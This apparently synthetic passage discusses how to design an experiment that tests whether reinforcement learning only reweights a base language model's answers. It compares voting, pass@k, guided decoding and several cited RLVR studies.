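To support a claim that guided decoding matches the RL model, the confidence interval for the difference in accuracy has to rule out a meaningful shortfall. Failing to detect a difference isn't enough, because a small study can miss a real one. If the two methods are equally accurate, a test on 1,300 problems has about an 80% chance of showing that guided decoding is less than 3 points worse.

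### What would each result show about reweighting?

Fan describes reinforcement learning and search at generation time as two ways of using compute to reach the same posterior, a reweighted distribution over answers. If so, the base model should start behind the RL model and close the gap as its compute budget grows.

The best evidence for reweighting would be a base model that catches up with the RL model by voting alone, on hard new problems. Voting adds no outside information, so the base model must already have favored the right answers. It could still have reached them by poor reasoning. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) gives a clear example in which Qwen2.5-7B must fit as many activities as possible into a schedule. When answers were graded only on the number of activities, the base model quickly reached a pass@k near 1, because the number is never above 16. When the list had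 to be exactly right, the base model had a pass@256 of 0.14 and the RL model 0.64. The experiment should therefore include some problems where a program can check the whole solution.

The base model might instead lose under voting but match the RL model on pass@k, which can be calculated from the existing answer pools. This would mean that the base model can produce correct answers, but that they aren't its most common ones. That result would also be consistent with RL reweighting the base model's answers to favor correct ones over those that were merely likely.

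If only the guided base model catches up with the reasoning model, the result is harder to interpret, because the guide was itself trained with a correctness reward. The result would show that changes learned by a small model carry over to a larger one, which can supply the other abilities needed. If the guide scores just as well alone, the result provides almost no evidence about the larger base model.

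Catching up on old problems but not on new ones of equal difficulty would point to memorization.

If the RL model stays ahead on hard new problems at all four budgets, it would be the better choice for anyone with a budget of up to 64 units, but it might still be a reweighted base model. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that on a leg-counting puzzle task, ProRL solved 28% of questions in one attempt and its base model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the base model reached 40% and ProRL 30%. An experiment that stopped at 64 units could easily miss such a reversal.

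The same study found 48 questions, 39 of them outside mathematics, that a later ProRL model solved and the base model never did. A fair comparison would sample thousands more base-model answers to each question like these, provided the correct answer is hard to guess. On AIME 2024, the base model reached 93.3% with 8,192 attempts per question, but guessing random integers from 0 to 999 would score even higher with that many attempts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues add that no finite number of attempts can reveal every solution a model is able to produce, so a long run of failures by the base model doesn't prove that the RL model learned something new.

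Applying guidance to the RL model as well as the base model helps show whether guidance and training make the same change. If guidance helps the base model a lot and the RL model hardly at all, the changes are probably much the same. Ji and colleagues found this pattern with power sampling. The summary method of Wu, Qu and colleagues gained 16.9 points without GRPO training and 11.9 with it, using a larger token budget than the plain answers had. Most of its gain is therefore separate from what GRPO taught the model. A stronger model has less room to improve, so this comparison should also use odds, which are less sensitive to the ceiling.

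Any of these results would apply only to the training recipe tested. In the token-swapping tests of *Sparse but Critical*, stronger RL models such as DAPO generally needed more swaps before their gains appeared in the base model or disappeared from the RL model. A base model that matches a mild GRPO run might not match a stronger one, so the experiment needs repeating with a second recipe and a second model family.
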